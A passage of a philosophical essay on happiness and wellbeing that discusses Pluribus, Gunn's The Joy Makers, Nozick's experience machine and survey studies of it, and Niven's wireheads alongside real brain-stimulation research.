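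The Others have no wars, crime or racism, and they are extremely kind. They give the immune almost anything they ask for, and even bring Carol a live hand grenade when she asks for one, whereas a humanoid would take away a child's wooden blocks. They seem unable to lie to her directly, though they leave things out. They won't kill anything, including plants, so they won't even pick an apple. They get some of their protein from people who have already died, and they expect many of their number to starve within about ten years. Like the humanoids, they can't relax their rule against harm, even when following it will hurt them.

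Like the humanoids, the Others obey people with one major exception. They will give Carol a grenade if she asks, but they won't stop trying to make her join them. Zosia, the woman they send to look after her, compares this to throwing a life preserver to someone who is drowning. The comparison assumes that Carol needs rescuing, which she disputes. A drowning person already wants to breathe and would be grateful for the rescue without having her mind changed, but Carol doesn't want to join.

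Consent does restrain the Others to some extent. To infect an immune person, they must tailor the virus using her stem cells, and they won't take these from her body unless she agrees. Carol refuses, but in the season finale Zosia admits that they are getting the cells from eggs Carol froze years earlier, and that the virus should be ready in about a month. The Others have kept to the letter of her refusal by not taking cells from her body, but they know she refused because she didn't want to join.

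The finale opens with Kusimayu, a teenage girl in a Peruvian village who does want to join the Others. She breathes in the virus they have made for her while her neighbours chant. She has a seizure and wakes up as one of the Others. The chanting stops immediately. The villagers let their animals out and leave the village with Kusimayu, who abandons a young goat she had been fond of.

Her case is the most favourable to the Others, because she wanted the change beforehand and approves of it afterwards. Still, it isn't clear that she knew what she was agreeing to. She may have hoped to share her family's life in the village, which the villagers seem to have kept going only for her. She also chose after everyone she knew had joined, which the Others had brought about. Sledge consented in worse conditions, on the floor and unable to breathe, but in both cases the caretaker had removed most of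 the alternatives before it asked.

Carol and Zosia are lovers and have been travelling together for weeks when Zosia makes her admission. Carol then goes home with an atom bomb and offers to help Manousos Oviedo, another of the immune, who wants to undo the Joining or, if he can't, kill the Others.

Viewers have often compared the Others, who are tirelessly eager to please, to chatbots, which companies train partly on people's approval. Gilligan has said in interviews that he had the idea years before chatbots were in the news and wasn't thinking about AI. He dislikes AI, though, and the credits state that humans made the show. In the Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno suspects that the show is a comment on the hive mind of the internet, where people act on their worst impulses because one person's suffering isn't felt by all. Gilligan prefers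 to hear viewers' interpretations and hasn't endorsed any one of them.

Gilligan said the writers were about halfway through working out the story for the second season and that filming was still months off, according to EntertainmentNow's *'Pluribus' Creator Reveals Huge Update About Season 2*. He told reporters the show would return in the same month as before but that he didn't know the year. TVLine's *Vince Gilligan Offers A Pluribus Season 2 Update* guesses November 2027. The new season may well show something about the Others that changes how we should judge them.

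### Mill's test

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill also applied the test to ways of living, and used it to argue that it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". The fool may disagree, but unlike Socrates, he knows only his own side of the question.

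Nobody in *With Folded Hands* passes this test and also supports the humanoids. Sledge no longer remembers inventing or hating them, so he can't compare his present life with his old one. The same is true of the man who tried to shoot him. Underhill remembers, but he is lying to avoid brain surgery. Aurora has lived both with and without the humanoids, has not yet had the operation, and loathes them.

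The Others do much better on Mill's test. They remember being billions of separate people, nobody is threatening them, and they prefer being joined. Carol has known only one of the two lives, which puts her in the position of Mill's fool. Her disgust at joining might be no better evidence against it than a child's disgust at a vegetable he has never tasted. Someone who takes Mill's test seriously can't dismiss this possibility just because Carol is the heroine.

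The Others outnumber the remaining individuals by billions to thirteen, but they share one mind, so their reports of happiness count as the testimony of a single witness. When Zosia says that she is happy, the mind speaking through her also wants Carol to join. The humanoid that vouched for Sledge's happiness had a similar interest in being believed. The Others' testimony could still be good evidence, since they know far more than Carol does about what separate lives were like.

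Mill also required a competent judge to be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both ways of life, and this requirement matters more here. It follows from his explanation of why many people who love poetry in their youth later sink into laziness and easy pleasures. Their choice didn't count against poetry, he argued, because they had lost the ability to enjoy it before they gave it up. He wrote that the capacity for nobler feelings is in most people "a very tender plant", which dies easily if they don't use it. The Others can remember having private thoughts but can no longer have them, so Mill could rule them out as judges.

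But he would have to rule out Carol too, because she can't appreciate the joined life while she remains a separate person. If nobody can enjoy both lives, the test has no competent judges and can't establish which life is better. It works best for pleasures that one person can alternate between, such as opera and darts.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful but that you can't understand it until you try. You can't imagine the new life well enough to judge it, and the change would alter what you care about, so it isn't obvious whether your present or future preferences should guide you. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Kusimayu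 might have answered yes. Carol answers no, and on Paul's approach she isn't mistaken just because those who have already changed are happy.

### Can an altered judge still be a good one?

People who distrust the Others usually say that the virus has made them unreliable witnesses, and in one respect this is right. Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose Carol starts by thinking that joining is equally likely to make a life better or worse. If the virus makes everyone approve in either case, Zosia's approval should leave Carol's probability that joining makes a life better at 50%. If everyone whose life got better would approve, but only three in ten of those whose lives got worse, one person's approval should raise that probability to 1 / (1 + 0.3), or about 77%.

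A hedonist would reject this framing. If only feelings count, anyone who approves although her life got worse must be mistaken or lying about how she feels. If Zosia really does feel wonderful, her life is going well. The worry about evidence should therefore trouble only people who already think that something besides good feeling matters. They also need an argument for that view, and the fact that the virus causes approval isn't one.

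Even for them, the fact that a change altered the judge can't be enough to reject his opinion of it, because good changes do this too. A severely depressed man may believe that nothing is worth doing and that treatment is pointless. Six months later he has recovered and is very glad that his wife talked him into seeing a doctor. The treatment has altered his mood, his desires and his opinion of the treatment. We trust his later opinion anyway, and it would be perverse to say that he could judge only while he was depressed.

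Recovery can give a person back his old self, as it does for the man who enjoys fishing again, whereas the virus replaces him. This distinction doesn't cover people who have been depressed since childhood. They have no happier self to go back to, yet their gratitude seems just as trustworthy. A caretaker can also easily make a new self look like an old one, as Sledge's case shows. If Underhill hadn't known better, the story about the tumour would have convinced him that the surgeons had restored Sledge to health.

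Another suggestion is that recovery makes people see things more accurately. The depressed man thought his friends were sick of him, and he could check that he was wrong. But this suggestion favours the Others over Carol, because each of them now knows every language and all of science. Moreno mentions that Schopenhauer and some Eastern philosophies consider it a tragic delusion not to see that we are all one. If they are right, the virus has cured that delusion. Anyone who disagrees would have to argue about metaphysics with the Others, who are better informed.

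A better way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person judging could still have reached the opposite verdict. People who recover with the help of antidepressants often complain about them. Some put on weight or lose interest in sex, and others say they feel flat and stop taking them. A patient's statement that she is glad she took them is therefore informative, because plenty of people in her position say otherwise. None of the Others regrets joining. People rescued from a fire are unanimous too, but any of them would change her mind if she learned that the smoke was harmless and the firefighter had broken her back for nothing. The Others know that the Joining killed a great many people and that starvation is coming, yet neither fact has led any of them to wonder whether the Joining was a good idea.

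The approval of the joined is therefore very weak evidence for Carol, and her own horror may not be much stronger, but this doesn't prove that the joined are worse off. Manousos might be able to get her better evidence. He has found a strange radio frequency and was testing it on the Others when Carol stopped him with a shotgun. If he could use it to separate some of them, they would have experienced both states, and the virus would no longer be producing their opinions. Separation would change them too, and they might prefer whichever state they were in. But if most of them asked to go back, Carol would have a much stronger reason to join than anything Zosia has told her.

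## The Joy Makers and Nozick's experience machine

In James Gunn's novel *The Joy Makers* (1961), nearly everyone signs up for engineered happiness, unlike Carol, who never agreed to join the Others, and Underhill, who refused to sign the humanoids' papers. A company sells guaranteed happiness and delivers it. Some 150 years later, a computer keeps most of humanity floating in fluid and dreaming. Gunn published the novel's three parts as magazine stories in 1955. The last is very similar to the experience machine that Robert Nozick proposed in 1974.

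### Happiness in exchange for everything you own

Joshua Hunt runs an electronics factory, fights with the union, drinks too much and has an ulcer. Small advertisements for a company named Hedonics, Inc. start appearing in his town, and people begin greeting him with "Joy!" He makes an appointment, mainly to expose a fraud. For an introductory $100, he sits in a diagnostic chair that cures his cold and his ulcer within minutes. The company then offers to guarantee his happiness for life in return for everything he owns and will earn. According to *James E. Gunn* (MPorcius, 2022), a blogger's account of the original magazine stories, the company measures each customer's personality precisely enough to tell him which job to take and whether to marry and have children.

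Hunt's wife signs up, and half his savings go to the company. He tries to stop Hedonics and discovers, as Underhill did, that the people who could help him are already satisfied customers. Here, though, the customers really do seem happy, and every employee has passed a test for altruism. Hunt eventually changes his mind and wants to join, but according to Kirkus Reviews (1983), the company won't let him back in.

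Reviewers disagree about how seriously to take *The Joy Makers*. Science Fiction Ruminations reads the first part as a satire on Scientology, which was gaining followers in the early 1950s. MPorcius first took it as a celebration of rule by experts, then wondered whether Gunn was mocking people who want such rule.

The contract at least states its price, unlike the humanoids' free trial, but a customer who has given up his property and future wages can't easily leave. Because the company has promised happiness for a fixed sum, it saves money whenever changing the customer is cheaper than changing his circumstances. If a man longs for a yacht, the company can either buy him one or pay for a few sessions of therapy to remove the longing. Altruistic employees might still buy the yacht, but if they thought therapy would make him just as happy, they could choose that and spend the difference on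 somebody else.

### The Hedonist's techniques

The second part is set in 2035. A constitutional amendment made happiness the law in 2004, and unhappiness is illegal. Officials called hedonists each look after a ward of a thousand people. The hero, a 53-year-old man whom Gunn mostly calls the Hedonist, is his ward's doctor, teacher, priest and chief of police. He decides who may marry and bans sad stories. A reader's review on LibraryThing (*James Gunn (1) (1923–2020)*) quotes a line from the novel that calls an unhappy man "a deadly focus of social disintegration".

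According to Fantasy Literature's review, *The Joy Makers by James Gunn*, the Hedonist teaches people four techniques: substituting, devaluing, projecting and suppressing. The names sound like the defence mechanisms of psychoanalysis, and most people have used some version of them. Suppose a woman wants to sing opera but doesn't have the voice. She can substitute another aim and join a choir. She can devalue opera by telling herself that its singers lead wretched lives, or suppress her wish to sing it whenever it comes up. Projecting usually means attributing one's own feelings to someone else, so she might decide that her mother wanted the career and she didn't.

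The Hedonist also changes people's circumstances. He prescribes plastic surgery and fashion advice for a woman who is unhappy because she can't find a man, whereas a violent man gets a lobotomy. A hedometer measures how happy people are, regardless of what made them happy. In a blurb on Fantastic Fiction, the novel's publisher asks whether, once the law requires everyone to be happy, it matters if people get what they want or are just happy with what they have.

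The Hedonist cares more about who does the work. He thinks people have to achieve happiness for themselves, with guidance, and that a government can't simply give it to them. This defends his techniques fairly well, since a woman who tries to care less about opera is pursuing her own aim. It defends his ward much less well, because the training starts before school age and people who fail at it face lobotomy, as charlesdee (2013) points out in *The Joy Makers*. The woman in the ward is free to choose between substituting and devaluing, but she isn't free to go on wanting to sing and be sad about it.

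The Council that governs the hedonists has an easier method. It has developed an entertainment called the "sensies" into the "realies", dreams so convincing that people can be completely happy without leaving their rooms. The Hedonist opposes the plan and escapes a lobotomy. He tries to rally the other hedonists, but they are frightened or worn out. Lira, an old friend from his training, has been addicted to neo-heroin for years. Looking after a thousand people's happiness has made the hedonists miserable, and many are eager for the dreams to start. Huxley's World State also depended on caretakers who gave up some of their own contentment, but one of them, Mond, could bear the loss.

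The realies close the gap between what people want and what they have in a new way, by changing what people believe they have. In a realie, the tenant with noisy neighbours would still want a quiet flat and her real flat would still be noisy, but she would dream that she had a quiet one. A hedonist philosopher (as opposed to one of Gunn's officials) sees no harm in this if the tenant enjoys the dream, but a desire theorist does. They disagree in the same way about the friends who secretly deceive you.

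### Five billion dreamers

By about 2150, three million colonists live underground on Venus and are slowly making its surface habitable. They have heard nothing from Earth for fifty years when mechanical duplicates start replacing some of them. They send D'glas M'Gregor, a combine driver who doesn't much enjoy his job, to Earth to find out what is going on. He lands in a spotless, deserted city where the vending machines still work. The only person he can find is Susan, who is hiding in a ruined library with a large collection of guns.

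Nearly all of Earth's five billion people lie in cells full of amniotic fluid. Umbilical cords feed them, and a central computer, which has replaced the Council, supplies their dreams. It tells D'glas that it is following its instructions to make people happy, as efficiently as it can. The duplicates on Venus are its scouts, and it intends to make the colonists happy too.

D'glas replies that real happiness comes from overcoming risks and obstacles, and he tells Susan that permanent heaven on demand would have been "constant hell". This is a weak objection, because the computer can supply obstacles. One of the dreams it gives D'glas is a jungle hunt with a succession of vicious panthers. If people need danger and hard work to feel happy, a good enough machine will let them dream of both. It can't give them an actual achievement, but D'glas would have to explain why that matters if the dreamers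 can't tell the difference.

D'glas and Susan discover that anger disrupts the computer's hold on them. They reach its control room and order it to make itself happy. It gives itself pleasant dreams and stops doing anything else, which leaves most of the five billion to die in their cells.

Gunn then adds that D'glas and Susan can never be sure they escaped, since the computer could have given them a dream about defeating it. D'glas looks up at the sky, shrugs and wonders what difference it would make. This is a surprisingly relaxed response from someone who has just let billions of people die. He did have to protect Venus, but if it doesn't matter much whether he is in a cell himself, it's hard to see what was so terrible about the dreamers being in theirs.

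### Nozick's machine and his three reasons

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks you to imagine that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose the experiences in advance from a large library. Every two years you come out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next set. Inside, you don't remember that you are in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse.

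Nozick's first reason for refusing to plug in is that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. In the tank, you would feel as if you were writing a novel without actually writing one. His second reason is that we want to be a certain kind of person. He says there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty, and he calls plugging in a kind of suicide. His third reason is that the machine confines us to a man-made world and cuts us off from any deeper reality.

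Nozick can't mean the remark about suicide literally. If the people in Gunn's cells were already as good as dead, D'glas would have done them little harm by switching off their computer, and surely he did them great harm. The remark might still be true in a weaker sense, if the character and projects of the person who chose the tank disappear in it.

Philosophers usually set out the argument against hedonism in these steps:

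1. If pleasure is all that matters to us, we have no reason to choose a less pleasant life over a more pleasant one.
2. Life in the machine would be more pleasant than life outside it.
3. So if pleasure is all that matters to us, we have no reason to stay out of the machine.
4. We do have a reason to stay out of the machine.
5. So pleasure isn't all that matters to us.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Nozick can make step 2 true by stipulation. Most of the debate is about step 4. The conclusion also doesn't by itself refute hedonism about wellbeing, because things can matter to us without being good for us. A soldier may care more about his friends' lives than his own and still be worse off when he dies for them. The argument refutes hedonism only if the reason in step 4 concerns how well the person's own life goes.

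### Which reason is about agency?

The first reason most directly concerns agency. The novelist in the tank has an aim, but nothing she does affects any book, or even the dream, since she chose what would happen before she went in. The second reason overlaps with the first, because being brave or kind depends largely on what one chooses to do. Contact with reality is separate from agency, since a paralysed man watching the street through a hospital window has the first but very little of the second.

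In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds, unlike Nozick's machine, are usually open-ended. What happens in them depends on their users' choices, so people could be genuinely brave or kind there. In *The Virtual Society* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, Rodley lists other differences from Nozick's machine. Users of Chalmers's imagined world know they are in a simulation, meet other real people, and can leave when they like. Rodley also points out that Chalmers's argument relies on his view that virtual events are real. If that view is wrong, it isn't clear that anyone in a virtual world really does anything.

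The presence of other people should settle at least part of that worry. If one user spends an evening comforting another whose mother has died, he has been kind to her, even though the room they sit in is virtual. He might well object less to this world than to the tank. If he still objects, it is probably for Nozick's third reason, that the machine limits us to a man-made reality. Chalmers replies that cities are man-made too. Rodley doesn't think this reply is enough, because cities belong to the same physical world as everything else and affect it.

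Nozick tried to separate his reasons by imagining two more machines. A transformation machine could turn you into any kind of person you wanted, which deals with the second reason. A result machine could produce any result in the real world that you would have produced by your own efforts. He thought people would still be dissatisfied, because the machines would be living their lives for them. This is more convincing for some activities than others. Somebody who wants to get rid of malaria should just use the result machine, and it would be vain to insist on doing it herself. But a father who wants to bring up his daughter wants to do it himself, as well as wanting her to be well brought up. The humanoids worked rather like result machines, and Gay gave up the violin because they could produce the music without her.

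### Yudkowsky and the joy of discovery

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, presents a version of the problem without a tank. The futurist Greg Stock had told Yudkowsky that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take one.

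He decides that the beautiful pictures a screensaver makes in a locked room are worth nothing, because nobody sees them. Similarly, he thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and also takes joy in it. The pill supplies only the joy. He also cares whether people reach a good outcome by their own efforts or because a "puppet master" arranged it, even if they would never find out. This comes close to listing agency as good in itself, though he is describing what he values in the future of humanity as well as what would make his own life go better.

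A reader replying to the post suggests that Yudkowsky must value discovery because valuing it makes him happy. This is hard to believe, because Yudkowsky grants that the pill would make him happier than science does and still refuses it. The reader could say that Yudkowsky refuses because the thought of taking the pill makes him uncomfortable now. But he would then be giving up years of greater joy to avoid a moment's unease, which is a strange choice for someone who cares only about how he feels.

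Another reader doubts that the pill could work, because the mind would look for a memory of the accomplishment and find none. That is a fair objection to a pill, but it doesn't apply to Nozick's machine, which supplies the false memory as well as the feeling.

Stock's prediction raises a more practical worry than Nozick's tank because it doesn't involve deceiving anyone or locking them up. A chemist could take the pill on Saturday and go back to the laboratory on Monday. But if Stock is right, she will gradually stop going, because the laboratory is a less enjoyable way to get the same feeling. A pill that made her want to do chemistry would have a very different effect.

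### Asking people whether they would leave

Nozick didn't test whether people would refuse the machine. Those who do refuse may be partly influenced by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's present situation just because it is the present one. People also worry that the machine might break down or that the wires would hurt, although Nozick rules out such problems.

The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested reversing Nozick's thought experiment. You wake up in a white room in the year 2659, and a woman explains that the life you remember is a program you chose forty years ago. The company wakes its clients every ten years to check that they are satisfied, and you have chosen to continue three times. You can now go back to your friends and projects with no memory of this conversation, or end the program. Someone who would refuse Nozick's offer but return to this program seems to care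 more about keeping the life they have than about whether it is real.

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could disconnect. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine mostly because they prefer the status quo.

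If the groups were equal, each had 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. With a group that small, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure from about a third to three-quarters. The effect of the prison is too large to be chance.

The reversed case also doesn't remove status quo bias, but makes it favour the machine. And it changes what the machine offers, because the students were choosing between an unfamiliar reality and the lives they already had, including their parents and friends, rather than between reality and a lifetime of bliss. The students who turned down Monaco gave up reality, which Nozick says we want, and quite possibly a more pleasant life, which a hedonist would say they should want. They seem to have been attached to their own lives, and neither pleasure nor contact with reality fully explains that.

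Dan Weijers tried to find a version of the thought experiment that favours neither side. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% of the people he asked refused an offer close to Nozick's original, and their explanations often included fears that the machine would fail. He then described a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who had enjoyed the machine half far more. This left much less room for status quo bias, since neither condition was the stranger's status quo and the respondents weren't choosing for themselves. They were fairly evenly divided on what would be best for him, and Weijers concluded that the case doesn't strongly support or refute theories on which wellbeing depends only on mental states. The new version may introduce a different bias, because people often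 care more about a stranger's comfort than about his ambitions.

In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2017), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the classic machine with two pills. In their two experiments, 29% of people accepted the machine, while 53% accepted an "experience pill" that gives pleasant experiences without a tank or electrodes. 89% accepted a "functioning pill" that improves people's abilities instead of manipulating their experiences.

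The rise from 29% to 53% suggests that many people who refuse the machine are put off by the equipment. The rise from 53% to 89% seems to support Nozick more, because people prefer to be able to do things. A hedonist could reply that capable people tend to enjoy themselves, and that someone might choose the functioning pill for that reason. The figure would count against hedonism only if the people who chose the functioning pill believed that the experience pill would give them more pleasure in the end.

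We can combine two of these results to estimate roughly how much status quo bias matters. When asked whether they would enter the machine, 29% of Hindriks and Douven's respondents said yes. Among the students De Brigard asked to imagine they were already inside, 46% of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. If status quo bias were equally strong in both directions, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the share who would choose the machine without any bias would be halfway between, at 37.5%. The two studies used different stories, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that status quo bias can change many people's answers without explaining why most people refuse.

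Kelly Inglis also removed the simulated world. *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (2021) describes a future in which everyone is plugged into a machine that produces only pleasure, an effect closer to direct brain stimulation than to a dream. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future, which Inglis took as evidence against hedonism. But she asked about all of humanity, so some respondents may have objected more to the end of history than to any one person's life in the machine. Even so, very few wanted pleasure alone, whereas many people will accept the experience pill's illusion of friends and work.

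### What the percentages can't settle

Step 4 requires only *some* reason to stay out of the machine, even if other reasons outweigh it. A man who would rather dream than spend his life in prison may still be sorry that it is a dream. Nozick's conclusion is therefore compatible with 87% of De Brigard's prison group choosing to stay in the machine. Evidence for simple hedonism would have to show that people are indifferent between a real life and an equally pleasant simulated one, not just that they would sometimes choose the simulation.

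Refusals also prove less than Nozick's supporters would like. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that we probably came to care about reality because people who keep track of it tend to be happier. Someone who doesn't know that his business is failing will usually suffer for it later. The preference for reality would then be a useful habit that persists in the one imaginary case where it does no good. This is a plausible account of where the preference came from, but it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake, since we may have learned to care about our children's happiness in a similar way.

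Eden Lin's *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016) offers critics of hedonism a better argument than asking whether people would plug in. Lin compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. One woman writes novels that people read, and has friends who love her. Another has identical experiences in a tank. A hedonist must say their lives go equally well, but many people think the first woman has the better life. Status quo bias can't explain that judgment, because the comparison doesn't ask anyone to leave their current life. Lin claims only that this gives us some reason to reject hedonism, which seems about right. A hedonist can reply that we are picturing the second woman's limp body, or imagining how she would feel if she found out.

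The same method could test agency separately from contact with reality, which neither De Brigard's story nor the pills does. Both women would be in tanks. One lives through a script that she can't alter, although she always feels as if she is choosing. The other woman's choices determine what happens next, and by luck her life matches the script exactly. Their experiences are the same, and neither is in touch with the world outside. Anyone who thinks the second woman has the better life must believe that being able to choose is worth something even when it makes no difference to how she feels or to anything beyond the tank.

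## Niven's wireheads and what brain stimulation has shown

Larry Niven's device gives people pleasure without the imaginary life that Nozick's machine provides. In his novella *Death by Ecstasy*, which *Galaxy* magazine first printed in January 1969 as *The Organleggers*, people have a wire put into the pleasure centre of their brains and plug themselves into the mains. Niven took the idea from experiments on rats. Doctors have also given a few patients brain electrodes and a switch, so we can compare the fiction with real cases.

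### A dead man's grin

In a Larry Niven story set in 2123, an asteroid miner named Owen Jennison hasn't answered the door of his Los Angeles apartment for weeks. The building manager lets himself in and finds Jennison dead in an armchair, with a cord running from a wall socket to a cylinder called a droud in the top of his head. He has starved to death, although his kitchen is a few steps away and the building's supermarket delivers.

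Gil Hamilton, a policeman who used to mine asteroids with Jennison, doesn't believe his friend would do this to himself. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), the usual view in Niven's world is that people addicted to the current have only themselves to blame, because they knew the operation would addict them. Hamilton suspects that somebody forced the wire on Jennison, and he is right. It's a clever way to commit murder, because a victim would look exactly like a willing addict by the time the manager came in.

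The reviewer describes Jennison as smiling the whole time he starved. But in the opening scene, reprinted in AbeBooks' listing for *Death by Ecstasy*, he appears to grin because little is left of his face except dry skin over a skull. The characters assume the current felt wonderful, but they can't tell that from the body.

### Whether an addict can stop

People who blame the addict are judging a choice he made before the operation. Even if he made it freely, he gave up most of his agency by doing so. Louis Wu, the hero of Niven's later novel *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980), is the only recovered addict in Niven's stories. He is still addicted when an alien kidnaps him, but he manages to quit. Most of the others die of self-neglect, and the wire kills so many people with weak self-control that it affects human evolution. Niven also invented the tasp, a device that stimulates someone's pleasure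 centre from a distance. His characters consider it a violation to use one on someone without consent.

In Spider Robinson's *Mindkiller* (1982), Karen Scholz tries to kill herself by plugging in permanently, since the current will stop her wanting food and water. She is saved by chance rather than willpower, when a burglar breaks into her apartment, pulls out the plug and nurses her back to health. Robinson first published this episode as a short story, *God Is an Iron*, in *Omni* in 1979. Karen goes on to fight the people who sell the equipment. She has known life with and without the wire and is free to go back to it, so by Mill's test her opinion should count for more than that of anyone still plugged in. But Robinson invented her opinion, and real addicts might disagree.

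Both writers assume that people can't leave the wire because nothing else feels as good. The real experiments make this doubtful.

### What the rats did

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the place where it had received a current. They then gave fifteen rats a lever that switched on the current. Many of these rats had electrodes in or near the septal area, deep in the front of the brain. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. Later experimenters put electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, and those rats pressed several thousand times an hour.

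Olds also let rats press the lever for 48 hours without a break. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they collapsed from exhaustion, while those with electrodes further forward slowed sharply after four to eight hours. Rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they put up with stronger shocks for brain stimulation than for food.

Rats have also starved themselves for the current, as Niven's stories mention, but the experimenters offered food and stimulation together for only a limited time each day, so a rat that spent the session at the lever missed its only meal. This doesn't show what a rat would do with food beside it all day, which was Jennison's situation. Rats that worked to turn the current on would also often work to turn it off. This is hard to explain if the current was pure bliss, and the number of lever presses doesn't measure how it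 felt.

### What the patients said

In 1963, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two men who could stimulate their own brains. One, who had narcolepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated the septal area. He said it felt as though he was building up to an orgasm, but it never came, which frustrated him. The other, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. It made him feel that he was about to remember something, and he kept pressing it to try to recall the memory.

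Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a gay man of 24 who had often been hospitalised for suicidal depression. In 1972 Heath used the electrodes to try to make him heterosexual. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) calls the study one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of conversion therapy. Of all the patients, B-19 sounds most like one of Niven's addicts. In one three-hour session he pressed the button about 1,500 times, or once every seven seconds. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and he pleaded for a few more presses whenever the staff took the device away.

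The fullest account of a human wirehead comes from Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in the right thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to treat her chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. She kept the current at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, but never reached orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and she developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued even though the stimulation sometimes made her heart race dangerously. Portenoy and colleagues also found that it weakened the left side of her body and made her worse at verbal tasks. According to Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, a blogger's retelling of the case, she described the sensation as "pleasant discomfort".

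At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but she soon demanded it back. Over two years she developed anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. Her request for limits expressed a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed, because she wanted the current but also wanted to be stopped from acting on that desire. So she kept more of her agency than Jennison or Karen, but she needed help to use it, and her family had to decide which of her demands to obey.

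Doctors now use deep brain stimulation mainly for Parkinson's disease. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's who grew fond of the morphine-like feeling he got from switching his device on and off. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man who had an implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When his doctors tried higher voltages, he became extremely happy and said it was almost too much. They settled on a lower setting. He later asked for a little more current to be happier, but they refused because his symptoms were already under control.

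These are only six patients, all ill, and doctors wrote about them because they were unusual. More than a hundred thousand people have had such implants, and few have behaved like this. Still, it is odd that several of the six worked so hard for a feeling they described as frustrating, irritating or uncomfortable.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains cases like these by separating wanting from liking, which usually go together. Wanting, in his sense, is being driven to get something or repeat it, while liking is enjoying it. Wanting of this kind is more like a craving than a considered aim, so the woman with the thalamic electrode could want the current while sincerely asking her family to take it away.

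To study liking separately from wanting, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works, so they use facial expressions. Rats and human babies both lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. These reactions also depend on what the animal needs. A hungry rat licks its lips more at something sweet than a full one does, and a rat that is short of salt licks its lips at water saltier than the sea, which normally makes rats gape.

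Berridge and his colleagues then changed the level of dopamine, a chemical that many people still associate with pleasure. When they destroyed the neurons that supply it, rats no longer fed themselves, but they still licked their lips when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of these neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone else. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food and were harder to distract from it, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they got it. When researchers gave people drugs that release dopamine, the size of the increase correlated with how much they said they wanted more of the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

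A 1991 experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein comes closest to wireheading. A current in the lateral hypothalamus can make a rat eat greedily as well as press a lever. If the current caused eating by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more while it was on. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust, so the current made them eat without making them enjoy the food more.

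Lip-licking is imperfect evidence of pleasure, because babies born without most of their brains make the same faces, and it is unclear whether they feel anything. The drug studies help because their participants could say what they wanted and liked. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have suggested that the electrodes in patients like B-19 and the woman with chronic pain may have produced much more wanting than liking. This fits the woman better than it fits B-19, who said he felt pleasure. Their suggestion also explains how Heath's second man could keep pressing a button that annoyed him.

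If Berridge is right, a wirehead is almost the reverse of someone whose desires have been removed. An Epsilon in *Brave New World* wants little and gets it, and some neurological patients lose the will to do anything. A wirehead has one enormous desire that crowds out the others. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who has ten equally strong desires and has met six of them, becomes a wirehead. The wire gives her an eleventh desire, fifty times as strong as each of the others, which she satisfies all day while neglecting the rest. On Parfit's summative theory, her score rises from 2 to 40, because she now has 50 points of satisfied desire and 10 of frustrated desire. The share of her desires that are met, weighted by strength, rises from 60% to 83%. She is worse off only on Fehige's count of unmet desires, where her score falls from −4 to −10.

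Parfit imagined an addict who craves a daily injection that gives no pleasure. That case now looks less far-fetched, and desire theorists have more reason to follow Heathwood in counting only desires for things that really appeal to the person towards wellbeing.

### Do people seek only pleasure?

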